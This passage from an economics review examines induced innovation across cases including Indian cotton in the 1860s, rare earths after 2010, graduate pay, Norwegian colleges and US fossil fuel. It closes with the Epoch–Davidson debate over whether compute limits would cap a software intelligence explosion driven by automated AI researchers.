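British inventors worked on making Indian cotton, the available substitute, easier to use, rather than on saving cotton of all kinds, even though every variety was expensive during the war. Hanlon found no increase in patents for combing machines, which also wasted a lot of cotton, and the share of non-Indian cotton that mills wasted stayed at about 10 percent. By Hanlon's rough calculation, the share of Indian cotton wasted fell from 22 percent in 1862 to between 15.5 and 17.9 percent by 1866–68. These inventions reduced the need for American cotton, as the model predicts when σ is above 1.

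### Why the price of Indian cotton recovered

Hanlon collected cotton prices from *The Economist*. Indian cotton became much cheaper relative to American cotton after the war began, and by early 1862 its relative price was the lowest it would be between 1855 and 1876. The relative price began to rise in October 1862, returned to its pre-war level in 1863 and stayed there or higher until the mid-1870s. For most of that time, Indian cotton was still much more abundant relative to American cotton than it had been before the war.

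A rebellion in India cut British imports of Indian cotton to 361,000 bales in 1858, which raised its relative price. The relative price was about as high in 1866, even though Britain imported about five times as many bales that year (1,866,610).

Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more abundant relative to American cotton, but each had supplied only about 3 percent of British imports before the war, too little to attract many inventors. Their relative prices fell along with Indian cotton's and then mostly stayed low while supplies were plentiful. The main exception was Egyptian cotton in 1865–67, when harvests were poor. This comparison is the best evidence that new machines raised the price of Indian cotton, because the war's other effects on the market should have applied to all three varieties.

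Hanlon also considered whether buyers had moved to cheaper cloth and whether Indian cotton had improved. The study compares Indian cotton with low-grade American cotton, which would also have benefited from a move to cheaper cloth. On quality, the prices are for fixed grades, and contemporaries complained that Indian cotton was getting worse.

The timing is harder to explain. The price began to recover before gin patents peaked, and most ginning took place in India, so new gins had to reach India before they could be used. Hanlon replies that many carding and opening inventions already existed by October 1862, and that merchants could store cotton for up to a year in expectation of better machines. That may explain the start of the recovery, though it assumes merchants had considerable foresight.

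The new machines also seem too small an improvement to explain the whole recovery. If σ is 2, technology that augments Indian cotton has to double to offset a doubling of relative supply. By reducing waste, mills got only about 5 to 8 percent more yarn from each pound of Indian cotton. The machines presumably saved labour and time as well, but those savings would have had to be very large to account for the rest.

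Some of the recovery could have come from substitution. Mills had set up their machinery for American cotton, so at first they would take Indian cotton only at a steep discount. Once they re-equipped, the discount would shrink even if the new machines were of a known type. One of Dobson & Barlow's four designs was a Macarthy gin, a type an American had patented in 1840. Workers and managers would also have become better at handling Indian cotton with practice. Hanlon finds this learning by doing a more convincing alternative explanation than a general effort to reduce waste, and leaves the task of separating it from directed invention to later research.

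### Which σ fits the cotton case

Without state dependence, the model predicts that if σ is exactly 2, the relative price of Indian cotton will fall and then return to its old level, which is roughly what happened. Douglas Irwin had estimated σ between Indian and American cotton at 1.96, but Hanlon thinks one of Irwin's assumptions biases that estimate downwards.

In a 2013 draft, Hanlon estimated σ using the dates of the first bloom and first freeze in the American South, which affect the size of the crop. He concluded that σ was above 2 and therefore matched the theory. In the 2014 manuscript, he put the weather-based estimate above 5.5 but described the available estimates as too imprecise for a structural test.

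A σ of 5.5 would fit the model badly. Without state dependence, doubling the relative supply of Indian cotton would eventually raise its relative price more than elevenfold, and nothing like that happened. The war may have been too short to show the full effect, although some people at the time expected American production to stay low permanently once slavery ended. The result is easiest to reconcile with a σ close to 2, the value below which the model no longer predicts a full recovery.

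Strong bias strictly requires the relative price of Indian cotton to rise above its pre-war level, not just recover, but Hanlon found it clearly above that level only in several years of the late 1860s. The evidence that inventors turned to Indian cotton is therefore much firmer than the evidence that they raised its relative price above what it had been when Indian cotton was scarce.

### Rare earths after 2010

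Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use in small amounts, for example in the magnets of electric motors. In 2009 China mined 98 percent of the world's supply. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72 percent, and in September it stopped shipments to Japan during a territorial dispute. Prices rose between 10 and 45 times by 2011. China removed the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

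Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, compared industries by how much they depended on rare earths that are hard to replace. They used a language model to find patents for using rare earths more efficiently or replacing them, and to assign each to an industry. One patent, from the Korean firm Daesung Electric, describes a position sensor that needs no rare-earth magnet and gives the recent rise in rare-earth prices as a reason for the design.

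Outside China, an industry whose dependence on rare earths was one standard deviation higher had about 7.4 percent more of these patents after 2010. This figure isn't directly comparable to the tripling in cotton, because it measures an industry's accumulated stock of patents, which changes slowly, and leaves out any increase that all industries shared.

Outside China, the more dependent industries also increased their exports faster, by 0.35 percentage points a year for each standard deviation of dependence. The effect was clear in Japan and weaker in Europe. In the United States, the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, except in a comparison with the same industries in China.

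Governments were promoting electric cars and wind turbines in the same years, which could also have increased patents and exports. Alfaro and colleagues controlled for subsidies, foreign demand and each industry's total patents. They also point out that new rare-earth patents fell back after 2015, when China lifted the quotas, although demand for green technology kept growing.

China's own industries provide another check, since they had plenty of rare earths but faced many of the same changes in technology. Their rare-earth patents did not clearly increase, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a response as large as the one elsewhere. The export comparison is more informative, because exports from industries that depend on rare earths grew significantly faster outside China than in China.

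These results support weak bias, because scarcity prompted inventions that reduced the need for the scarce input. But Alfaro and colleagues count a magnet that uses less rare earth and a motor that uses none as the same kind of progress, so the results can't show whether inventors mainly augmented rare earths or their substitutes.

Their estimates of σ between rare earths and labour run from 0.77 in transport equipment to 1.39 in textiles, and most are below 1. They assumed that the model is correct and worked out which σ would explain how each industry's patents moved with prices. The estimates are therefore useful for calculating a policy's effects, but they can't independently test whether invention follows σ as the model predicts.

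Alfaro and colleagues used the model to estimate how much invention helped. They represented the restrictions as an export tax that made rare earths three times as expensive for foreign firms as for Chinese ones. In the model, national output outside China fell by between 0.013 and 0.029 percent, compared with 0.041 to 0.076 percent if technology had stayed fixed, so invention prevented roughly two-thirds of the loss. Since they chose one of the model's settings to reproduce the observed patent response, any error in measuring that response would affect this estimate.

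The rare earths case can't be used to test for strong bias. Prices fell after 2011 partly because users needed less, but Alfaro and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to supply recovering. In the model, strong bias can't occur anyway where σ is below 1.

In late 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and in April 2025 it restricted several rare earths and rare-earth magnets in response to new American tariffs. The study's patent data end in 2018, so they do not cover any response to these measures. The new restrictions suggest that Chinese officials still considered foreign manufacturers dependent on rare earths, 15 years after the first shock.

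### American graduates

Acemoglu's 1998 account of graduate pay in the United States predicts the same sequence as in cotton. The number of graduates grew quickly in the 1970s, and their relative pay fell. That pay then rose in the 1980s, by which time inventors could have developed more tools for the larger number of graduates.

The timing fits the theory, but the theory was designed to explain this pattern, and no outside event separates the effect of supply from that of demand. Researchers also usually infer the bias of technology from wages, so wages can't provide independent evidence of it.

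The economists Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy offered a simpler explanation in 1992. If demand for graduates grows steadily, their relative pay falls when supply grows faster than demand and rises when supply grows more slowly, as it did in the 1980s. On this account, technology can favour graduates for reasons unrelated to their number. Computers, for example, might have favoured them because of advances in electronics.

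Katz and Murphy estimated σ between graduates and other workers at about 1.4. With that value, strong bias is possible in Acemoglu's model only if δ is above 0.6, and the outcome is stable only if δ is below about 0.71. The theory can therefore explain the American pattern only if δ falls within this narrow range.

### New colleges in Norway

Carneiro, Liu and Salvanes (2023), in *The Supply of Skill and Endogenous Technical Change*, studied a more informative change in supply. From 1969 the Norwegian parliament opened regional colleges around the country. Eight years after opening, a typical college had about a quarter as many full-time students as its area had college-educated workers in 1970. The colleges taught two- and three-year courses and did almost no research, so any effect on local technology had to come through their graduates.

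Carneiro and colleagues compared each municipality that got a college with a weighted combination of other municipalities with similar earlier trends. After a college opened, the supply of skilled workers and their earnings both rose relative to those of unskilled workers. At first, the extra skilled workers were mostly young, while relative earnings rose mostly for older skilled workers, who competed less directly with new graduates. In the longer run, relative earnings rose for both age groups. The effects were much stronger around colleges that taught science and technical subjects.

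Carneiro and colleagues also found in factory records that skilled workers had become more productive. This evidence is valuable because they estimated productivity from output and inputs, without using wages. Firms spent more on research and employed more people to do it.

A new college can also raise local wages because construction, staff and students bring money into a town. The programme was partly meant to revive stagnating regions, which may have received other help too. But general growth would not necessarily raise skilled pay relative to unskilled pay, and it does not easily explain why technical colleges had a larger effect.

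The increase in research is more ambiguous. It may reflect the market-size effect, but a new college also makes it easier to hire researchers for any kind of project. Research spending also does not show which workers the resulting technology served.

Firms may also have adopted methods that others had already invented. In the model that Carneiro and colleagues use, a firm switches to a more skill-intensive technology once it can hire enough skilled workers. Adoption alone is enough to produce an upward-sloping demand for skill, but Hicks's claim was about invention.

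### How few cases there are

| Case | Evidence on technology | Relative price or pay | Kind of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian cotton, 1861–75 | Patents by type of machine | Fell, then recovered to its old level or slightly above | Weak, and possibly strong |
| Rare earths, 2010–18 | Patents that save or replace rare earths | No clean test, because supply returned | Weak |
| American graduates | Mostly inferred from pay | Fell in the 1970s, then rose | Consistent with strong, but not a test |
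| Norwegian colleges | Productivity and research spending | Rose along with supply | Strong, perhaps through adoption |

Only the cotton and Norway cases come close to testing strong bias. There is good evidence of invention in the cotton case, but the price result is borderline. The result for pay in Norway is clearer, but there is little direct evidence of invention. In both cases the abundant input could replace the scarce one fairly easily, so neither shows how much invention can relieve a shortage when σ is low.

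Cross-country evidence is less favourable even to weak bias. If technology becomes biased towards an abundant input, a larger supply should lower the input's relative price less in the long run than in the short run. According to Hanlon, Bernardo Blum found the opposite in a 2010 study of trade data from many countries, and concluded that technology had become biased towards the scarcer input. Blum did not observe technology directly, and countries differ in many other ways, so Hanlon gives his study less weight than studies of single industries. But the single-industry studies cover only a few episodes, which economists may have chosen partly because the response was large enough to notice.

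## Can induced innovation remove a bottleneck, or only erode it?

British mills got through the cotton famine largely by switching to another kind of cotton. A bottleneck is harder to relieve because the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1. Other inputs can't easily replace the scarce one, so inventors have to make each unit of it go further. Acemoglu's model lets us calculate how much that helps.

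The usual elasticity of substitution holds technology fixed, but one can also calculate it after inventors have responded. In Acemoglu's 2002 model, the relative price of Z settles in proportion to (Z/L)^((σ+δ−2)/(1−δσ)). The elasticity is the percentage change in the input ratio for each one percent change in the relative price, so it is the inverse of that exponent with the sign reversed:

long-run elasticity = (1 − δσ)/(2 − δ − σ).

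This result is derived from Acemoglu's price formula, not estimated from data or quoted from the 2002 paper. The table gives its value for two levels of σ. It also gives the scarce input's share of income after the other input has grown a hundredfold, assuming each input started with half of all income.

| | Technology fixed | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity, σ = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 1 |
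| Elasticity, σ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Scarce input's share, σ = 0.2 | almost 100% | 98% | 89% | 50% |
| Scarce input's share, σ = 0.5 | 99% | 91% | 82% | 50% |

Invention always raises the elasticity, and by more when σ is low. Even if σ were zero, the long-run elasticity would be at least one half. But an elasticity that starts below 1 never passes 1, and it reaches 1 only when δ is 1, meaning that each kind of research builds only on its own past. Kennedy's income shares settle in that case. At any lower δ, the two inputs remain gross complements, so if the other input keeps growing, the scarce one's share of income still rises towards 100 percent, though more slowly than it would without invention.

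### Output can grow while the share stays high

The elasticity describes relative prices, and output can keep growing even when the scarce input is expensive. The ceiling on output from the first section assumes fixed technology. If inventors augment the scarce input by 2 percent a year, the ceiling rises by 2 percent a year, and an economy at the ceiling can grow at that rate for as long as the improvements continue.

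Such an economy is still constrained, because further growth in the abundant input adds almost nothing to output. Its growth rate depends on how fast inventors can improve the scarce input, and growth slows if that research slows. Whether invention removes a bottleneck therefore depends on how fast and for how long inventors can improve the scarce input, as well as on the long-run elasticity.

### American fossil fuel since 1949

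Fossil fuel is a good case to study because firms can do very little within a single year to use less of it. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2019), in *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity*, combined oil, coal and natural gas into one input and capital and labour into another, and joined the two with a CES function. Fuel's share of American output was about 3 percent in 1949. It rose steeply with the oil shocks of the 1970s, fell from 1981 until the late 1990s and then rose again, following the price of fuel closely throughout. That pattern suggests a very low elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two inputs, because the share would not have risen so much if firms could easily have used less fuel.

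Given a value for σ, the formula for energy's share can be solved for energy-augmenting technology:

A_E = (Y/E) × (s_E/γ)^(σ/(σ−1)),

where Y is output, E is fuel, s_E is fuel's share of output and γ is its weight in the CES function. With σ at 0.02, Hassler and colleagues found that A_E grew by 0.1 percent a year from 1949 to 1973 and by 2.54 percent a year from 1973 to 2009. At the first rate it would take almost 700 years to double, and at the second about 28.

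A shift from manufacturing to services could have produced the same break if services need less fuel. Hassler and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for manufacturing alone and found a similar but slightly weaker break. Their result doesn't rule out changes within manufacturing, such as importing steel that American mills used to make.

Technology that augments capital and labour grew relatively fast until about 1970, then slowed as energy-saving technology sped up. The slowdown coincided with the slump in American productivity growth. Hassler and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off, in which work on saving fuel takes effort away from other kinds of progress.

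The evidence for the trade-off is weaker than the evidence for the break. Their model assumes a fixed total amount of research, so faster progress in saving fuel has to mean slower progress elsewhere. Expensive fuel might also have lowered productivity without any change in research, for instance by leaving fuel-hungry machines idle. They also date the change in pattern to slightly before the first oil shock, which weakens the case that the shock caused it.

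### The identification problem

The break in 1973 depends on the assumed value of σ. In the 1970s Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez showed that economists cannot determine both σ and the bias of technical change from data on inputs, output and prices unless they restrict how technology can change. Without such a restriction, almost any σ will fit the data.

The formula for A_E shows why. Suppose the price of fuel doubles in a year and firms still use the same amount of fuel per unit of output, so fuel's share of output also doubles. The table shows what must have happened to energy-augmenting technology at different values of σ.

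| Assumed σ | Implied change in A_E that year |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | −1.4% |
| 0.2 | −16% |
| 0.5 | −50% |
| 0.9 | −99.8% |

Every row fits the same accounts exactly, so the accounts can't rule out a σ of 0.9. But that value implies that engineers lost nearly all their ability to use fuel productively in one year and would regain it if the price fell back, which isn't believable.

Hassler and colleagues first used this kind of argument informally. They reasoned that technology should change fairly smoothly, and the two series they calculated are smooth only if σ is between zero and about 0.05. They then estimated σ within a full model, in which firms plan ahead and research responds to the price of fuel. The estimate was 0.054 using a statistical method that approximates the model with straight lines, and 0.005 using one that does not. For both, they initially assumed that σ was probably higher,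 around 0.2 and 0.1 respectively, and the data pulled the estimates down.

This works reasonably well for year-to-year movements, but it doesn't separate invention from slow substitution. When σ is close to zero, the last term in the formula hardly changes, and A_E is almost the same as output per unit of fuel. Anything that raises output per unit of fuel over several years therefore counts as technology. A factory that replaces an old boiler with a more efficient model that was on sale all along would raise A_E. So would a power company that switches from coal to nuclear power, because the energy measure covers only fossil fuel. Hassler and colleagues deliberately count shifts towards products that need less fuel as technology too.

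Popp's patent study and the Sears catalogues both suggested that much of the response to energy prices was substitution, so inventors should not get all the credit for the acceleration after 1973. The figures are better evidence of how far an economy can adjust over decades, by whatever means.

### Where fuel's share settles

Hassler and colleagues prove that when σ is below 1 and technology improves at given rates, fuel's share stays balanced only if effective fuel happens to grow exactly as fast as the effective supply of capital and labour. Fuel's share goes to zero if effective fuel grows faster than that, and to 100 percent if it grows more slowly.

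Directed research removes the need for a coincidence, because inventors shift towards saving fuel as its share rises. As in Kennedy's model, the share settles at a level that depends only on how much of one kind of progress inventors must give up to get more of the other, not on how much fuel is left in the ground.

On the main estimates, slowing progress on capital and labour by 0.1 percentage points a year allows energy-saving technology to grow about 1.4 points faster. Because this trade-off is so favourable, inventors will work on saving fuel even when it is a small part of costs. Research stops shifting toward fuel when the combined income share of capital and labour is 13.7 times fuel's, or when fuel's share is 6.8 percent. Consumption then grows by 1.94 percent a year, somewhat more slowly than in the past. Without directed research, all income would eventually go to fuel.

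The published version, Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, keeps this conclusion and describes the long-run share as modest even if energy prices rise for ever. But the exact figure is uncertain for several reasons.

Hassler and colleagues also estimated the trade-off from movements over a decade or more, instead of from the full model. On that estimate, the trade-off looked much less favourable and the long-run share was about 14 percent. They regard 7 percent as a lower bound.

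The data also provide little information about one of the most important parameters, which governs how much energy-saving progress a given research effort yields. In the simpler estimation, its prior had a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.030. The posterior mean was 0.176, and the standard deviation was still 0.030. Hassler and colleagues report that the result does not seem very sensitive to the starting value, but six decades of data left them about as unsure of this parameter as before. They did learn a good deal about σ from the same data.

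The model's stable fuel share comes partly from a more basic assumption, that the growth of each technology depends only on the effort devoted to it, however far ahead or behind the other one is. In Acemoglu's terms, δ is 1. If energy research instead drew equally on progress in both fields, δ would be zero, and with σ near zero the long-run elasticity would be only about 0.5. Fuel's share would then keep rising as fuel became scarcer.

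Long-run data offer some support for it. In a preliminary study, *Finite Resources and the World Economy*, Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021) point out that natural resource prices are about as volatile as the American stock market, while the resources' shares of cost are fairly stable over long periods. We would expect this pattern if substitution were very hard within a year and much easier over decades.

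But the shares could also be stable because the inputs never became much scarcer. The same study finds no long-run upward trend in the prices of oil, coal, lead, zinc or copper, although fossil fuel prices did rise after the Second World War. Discoveries and cheaper extraction may have kept supplies growing, so that users had less need to economize. Better mining is also a response to scarcity, but it increases the supply of the input, so it can't help if that supply is fixed.

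### Where a long-run elasticity of 1 might come from

In 2005 the economist Charles Jones gave a reason to expect a long-run elasticity of exactly 1, even when firms can barely substitute one input for another in the short run. His argument concerned capital and labour, but it works for any two inputs. In his model, researchers find techniques by chance.

Suppose every technique needs Z and L in fixed proportions, so the short-run σ is zero. Each technique has two qualities: b_Z, its output per unit of Z, and b_L, its output per unit of L. Researchers have found N techniques, across which the two qualities are independent and each follows a Pareto distribution. In the simplest version, doubling the required quality always halves the number of techniques that qualify.

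About N/(b_Z × b_L) techniques are then at least as good as a given pair of qualities. The best available techniques lie where that number has fallen to about one, so b_Z × b_L = N. A firm will choose the technique on this frontier that leaves neither input idle, which means that Y = b_Z × Z = b_L × L. Multiplying the two expressions for Y gives Y² = N × Z × L, or

Y = √(N × Z × L).

This is a Cobb-Douglas function, with an elasticity of 1, so output has no ceiling as L grows, as long as there are techniques extreme enough to suit the new proportions. Each technique allows no substitution between inputs, so all the flexibility comes from choosing among techniques. Hassler and colleagues obtain the same result when a fixed percentage reduction in one technology always allows the same percentage gain in the other.

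The argument rests heavily on the Pareto distribution, in which excellent techniques are rare but not vanishingly so. An exponential distribution has a much thinner tail. Raising the required quality from 1 to 2 leaves 37 percent of techniques, but raising it from 10 to 20 leaves about one in 22,000. The frontier becomes b_Z + b_L = ln N, and the same steps give

Y = ln N / (1/Z + 1/L).

This is a CES function with a σ of 0.5, so the bottleneck has come back. Doubling the number of techniques from 1 million to 2 million raises output by only 5 percent, compared with 41 percent in the Pareto case.

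The long-run elasticity also depends on whether how well a technique uses one input is independent of how well it uses the other. If techniques that use one input well tend to use the other poorly, or tend to use it well too, the elasticity need not be 1.

Jones (2022) weakens the case for the Pareto distribution by showing that thin-tailed distributions can also produce exponential growth if new ideas are combinations of existing ones. The number of possible combinations rises so fast that even its logarithm can grow exponentially. In the example with the exponential distribution, the ceiling on output would then rise without limit, but σ would still be 0.5, and more L would still add very little.

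We can't use Popp's evidence of diminishing returns to energy research to choose between the two distributions, because returns diminish under both. So anyone who expects invention to raise the elasticity to 1 is assuming something about undiscovered techniques.

### Slow adjustment and the next round of research

Even if the long-run elasticity is close to 1, the time it takes to reach that value matters. Economists who study climate policy often use a Cobb-Douglas function for energy, which makes the full response to a tax immediate. *Energy Efficiency and Directed Technical Change* (Casey 2024) finds that this approach overstates how much a given path of energy taxes will reduce total energy use over time. In Casey's model, energy use falls as inventors develop more efficient equipment, so much of the response to a tax comes late.

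A simple calculation shows how much a delay can add to energy use. Suppose a tax will eventually halve annual use. If use halves at once, the economy uses as much energy over the next 50 years as it would have used in 25 years at the old rate. If use instead closes 5 percent of the remaining gap each year, the total is about 34 years' worth, or 37 percent more, even though annual use ends up nearly the same. In an earlier draft with the same title, Casey (2019) put the actual difference between the two kinds of model at 22 percent of cumulative energy use, which is best taken as a rough figure because it comes from a draft.

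Casey also finds that when an improvement comes from outside, such as a lucky scientific advance that makes equipment more energy-efficient, it increases the economy's energy use in the long run. The advance lowers what firms spend on energy, so inventors have less reason to look for further savings and turn to other projects. Output grows, and later equipment improves more slowly than it would have otherwise.

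Subsidies for research on energy efficiency, by contrast, permanently change what inventors earn from that research. In the published model, they reduce energy use in the long run. In the 2019 draft, they led to a large rebound, so the result seems to depend on details of the model. Casey also finds that a government that wants to cap total energy use does best by taxing energy, which encourages efficiency, and steering research towards raising output. Like the trade-off in the fossil fuel study, this implies that effort devoted to one input takes away from progress elsewhere.

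### How much of the loss invention has made good

Models can show how inventors might offset a shortage, but few studies have measured how much they did. The economists Jacob Moscona and Karthik Sastry did so for American farming, where a warming climate has made good growing conditions scarcer. They measured how much each crop's exposure to extreme heat had increased and compared this with new seed varieties and patents. They found that innovation had shifted towards the crops that heat threatened most, and that heat did less harm to farmland growing crops that had attracted this research.

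Inventors responded to harmful climate trends as Hicks would have predicted, but Moscona and Sastry estimated that innovation had offset only about 20 percent of the losses in farmland value that those trends would otherwise have caused since 1960. They expected it to offset about 13 percent of the damage by the end of the century.

Relief was also partial in the rare-earth and bracero cases, although Alfaro and colleagues' model-based estimate for rare earths was much higher. These studies measure different losses over different periods, so averaging their results would be wrong. The low figure for heat may partly reflect biology, since breeders can make maize more tolerant of hot weather but can't change the climate it grows in.

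### Total use of the scarce input

An energy-saving invention can still raise total fuel use, as in the bakery example. In 1865 the British economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal use by making steam power cheap enough for many new purposes.

The size of this rebound depends on how strongly people respond to a cheaper service. Suppose new cars travel twice as far on each litre, which halves the fuel cost of a kilometre. If the elasticity of driving with respect to that cost is 0.2, people drive 15 percent more and use 43 percent less fuel, instead of the 50 percent less they would use if they drove the same distance. If the elasticity is 1.5, they drive 2.8 times as far and use 41 percent more fuel. This calculation leaves out Casey's slower effect, in which better equipment also discourages the next round of research.

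Rebound is a problem for a government that wants to burn less coal. It matters much less when the question is whether a fixed supply limits output, because the whole supply will be used anyway and invention lets it produce more. In the model of fossil fuel, energy-saving technology makes the finite stock more valuable, but its owners still eventually sell all of it. How fast they sell it depends on people's patience, their willingness to accept uneven consumption, and the economy's growth rate.

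### Physical limits

Contrary to the assumption so far, inventors can't go on augmenting the scarce input for ever in a particular task. Lifting a tonne of water by 10 metres takes at least 98 kilojoules, whatever pump the farmer buys. A pump that turns half of its electricity into lift can at best be replaced by one that does the same work with half the electricity, at which point A_E for pumping reaches its maximum.

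A whole economy has more room to save a scarce input than a pump does, because people can change what they produce and buy. A farmer can grow a crop that needs less water, and consumers can spend more of their income on things that take little energy to make. The economy's limit is also harder to identify. In the long-run path in the study of fossil fuel, fuel use falls by 1.5 percent a year while output grows by 1.94 percent, so energy-augmenting technology has to grow by 3.49 percent a year, faster than the 2.54 percent that followed the oil shocks. Over a century, each unit of fuel would have to support 31 times as much output, and over two centuries almost a thousand times as much.

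If energy-augmenting technology stopped improving, output would approach a fixed ceiling under a constant flow of energy, such as sunlight, but would eventually shrink if energy came from a finite stock that has to run down. Hassler and colleagues point out that a steady flow also makes growth easier to sustain before any limit is reached, because energy-augmenting technology then needs to improve only as fast as output grows. This frees research for other work and lowers energy's long-run share.

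Inventors can remove a bottleneck by improving a substitute for the scarce input if σ between the two is above 1, as Papageorgiou and colleagues estimated for clean and dirty energy. Output can then keep growing even if nobody can get any more out of the old input. Sunlight, for example, is not subject to the limits on fossil fuel. But the substitute needs inputs of its own. Electric cars reduce the need for petrol but increase the demand for battery minerals, and Bastianin and colleagues found that inventors were already working on ways to use less of them.

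## Would automated researchers invent compute-saving methods?

Suppose AI systems learn to do a researcher's work, and cognitive labour grows 1,000-fold while research compute stays fixed. The new researchers still need compute for experiments, in which they train or run a model to test whether a change improves it. If Hicks was right, they should look for methods that need less compute.

People who forecast AI progress want to know whether automated researchers would invent compute-saving methods, because the answer affects whether a software intelligence explosion is possible. In such an explosion, AI systems would improve AI algorithms faster and faster without any extra hardware.

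### What the models predict

To apply Acemoglu's model, let Z be research compute, L be cognitive labour, and output be the pace of progress in AI software. A compute-augmenting invention lets one chip do the experimental work of several, perhaps by getting the same information from a smaller training run. A labour-augmenting invention makes each researcher's thinking more productive.

The ratio Z/L falls to a thousandth of its old level. When δ is zero, N_Z/N_L changes by a factor of (1/1,000)^(σ−1). At σ = 0.5 that factor is 32, so compute-augmenting technology rises 32-fold relative to labour-augmenting technology. At σ = 2 it is a thousandth, because inventors augment cognitive labour instead, to replace experiments. Both responses are biased against compute, and each divides compute's relative marginal product by 32 at given quantities. The model therefore predicts the direction Hicks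 expected whether σ is above or below 1. This is useful because Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ for AI laboratories fall on opposite sides of 1.

The model does not predict that invention will make up for the whole shortage. The table assumes that σ is 0.5 and that each input initially accounts for half of research costs.

| | No invention | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative rise in compute-augmenting technology | none | 32 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
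| Effective compute relative to effective labour | 1/1,000 | 1/32 | 1/10 | unchanged |
| Compute's share of research costs | 99.9% | 97% | 91% | 50% |

The relative change in technology also doesn't determine how fast research would go. With no invention, a thousand times as much cognitive labour doubles the pace of progress. If the laboratory also improves its compute-augmenting technology 32-fold and gives up nothing in exchange, the pace rises 61-fold. If it can only trade one kind of technology for the other, with their sum fixed, compute-augmenting technology rises 1.9-fold, labour-augmenting technology falls to 6 percent of its old level, and the pace rises only 3.8-fold. In both cases, compute-augmenting technology rises 32-fold relative to labour-augmenting technology. A real laboratory would probably fall between these two cases, because it keeps its old methods but has to spend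 effort on finding new ones.

The model also does not give a date. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a calibration in which algorithmic efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a 32-fold improvement would take a little over three years. That rate describes training runs in laboratories where people did the research and compute was growing, so it is only a rough guide to what automated researchers could do with a fixed stock of chips.

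### Epoch's objection

Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, has argued that limited compute would soon stop a software intelligence explosion. If σ is below 1, a software-driven acceleration can last only until compute becomes the bottleneck. Epoch knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it looked at other parts of the economy. One study put σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. With a value that low, Epoch thought, the acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, quotes this argument at length and responds to it.

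Davidson could not work out where the tenfold figure came from. When he tried to reconstruct it, with equal weights on the two inputs and ρ rounded to −0.4, he got a maximum pace about 6 times today's, no matter how many AI researchers there are or how clever they are.

The objection doesn't depend on a manufacturing estimate, because researchers usually can't tell which ideas will work without using compute to try them. Better planning can save some compute, but even when every experiment is designed as well as possible, the remaining ideas get harder to find.

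Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms. If so, a laboratory that stopped adding chips would also find it harder to improve its software. The similar rates are weak evidence of this dependence by themselves, since money and talent flowed into both fields over the same years.

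### Davidson's reply

Davidson expects compute and cognitive labour to substitute for each other more easily in AI research than capital and labour do in a factory. One of his reasons is Charles Jones's argument that the elasticity of substitution is close to 1 in the long run, because people find techniques that suit the new mix of inputs. On this view, millions of new AI researchers would not speed up progress much until they had reorganised research to make good use of abundant cognitive labour. In most industries that takes years or decades, but Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers might manage it in days or weeks.

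Jones's result holds only if very good techniques are common enough among those nobody has found yet, and no one knows whether that is true of AI experiments. Davidson suggests that researchers with plenty of time to think could save compute by running smaller experiments, designing them better, stopping failing ones early and optimising every part of the software. Some of these are known practices that laboratories would use more, which is substitution, but others would need invention.

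He also points out that economic estimates of σ come from adding more workers, whereas AI researchers may also become smarter and faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was 6 times, which is also the ceiling that Davidson derived from Epoch's figure. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are roughly right, either that ceiling is too low or a staff of excellent humans would already reach it.

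In a CES function with σ below 1, output depends mostly on the scarcest input. But there may be several routes to better AI, some of which need few large experiments, and researchers need only one of them to work. Ahmad's baker similarly could choose among ovens before building one. Researchers will be drawn to a route that needs little compute when compute is scarce, but that route still has to produce better AI.

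Finally, Davidson finds a low ceiling implausible in itself. After talking to AI researchers, he thinks unlimited superhuman talent would probably speed up progress at least tenfold, and he is somewhat sceptical of any ceiling below thirtyfold. He concedes that someone could simply accept a low ceiling.

Based on these arguments, he estimates that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, so σ is between 0.83 and 1 and the ceiling is at least 32. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 in under a year. Effective training compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.

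Different values of ρ within Davidson's range lead to noticeably different rates of progress well before cognitive labour has grown 100,000-fold, although he argues that they make little difference until about that point. With 1,000 times as much labour, the pace of progress rises 10-fold if ρ is −0.2 and 32-fold if it is 0. With 100,000 times as much, it rises 20-fold and 316-fold respectively.

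Epoch and Davidson may disagree less about σ than they appear to. A σ of 0.7 describes substitution with existing methods, while Davidson means what researchers could do after changing their methods. Under the previous section's formula for the long-run elasticity, 0.7 becomes 0.77 if δ is zero, and 0.83, the bottom of Davidson's range, if δ is about 0.63. So both could be right if compute-saving research builds largely on its own past. However, anyone who raises σ because experiments will become more efficient would be double counting if they also treated that efficiency as extra compute. Davidson recognises this, and treats more efficient experiments as a reason either to raise ρ or to count experiments instead of chips.

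### What past growth in compute implies

In the discussion of Davidson's note, one critic argued that the history of AI research rules out a low, fixed σ. The compute available for experiments had varied by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while the number of people working on frontier AI had varied by only three or four. If the two inputs were strong complements, a shortage of researchers would long ago have made extra compute nearly worthless. Companies would also have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips got cheaper, but they have not.

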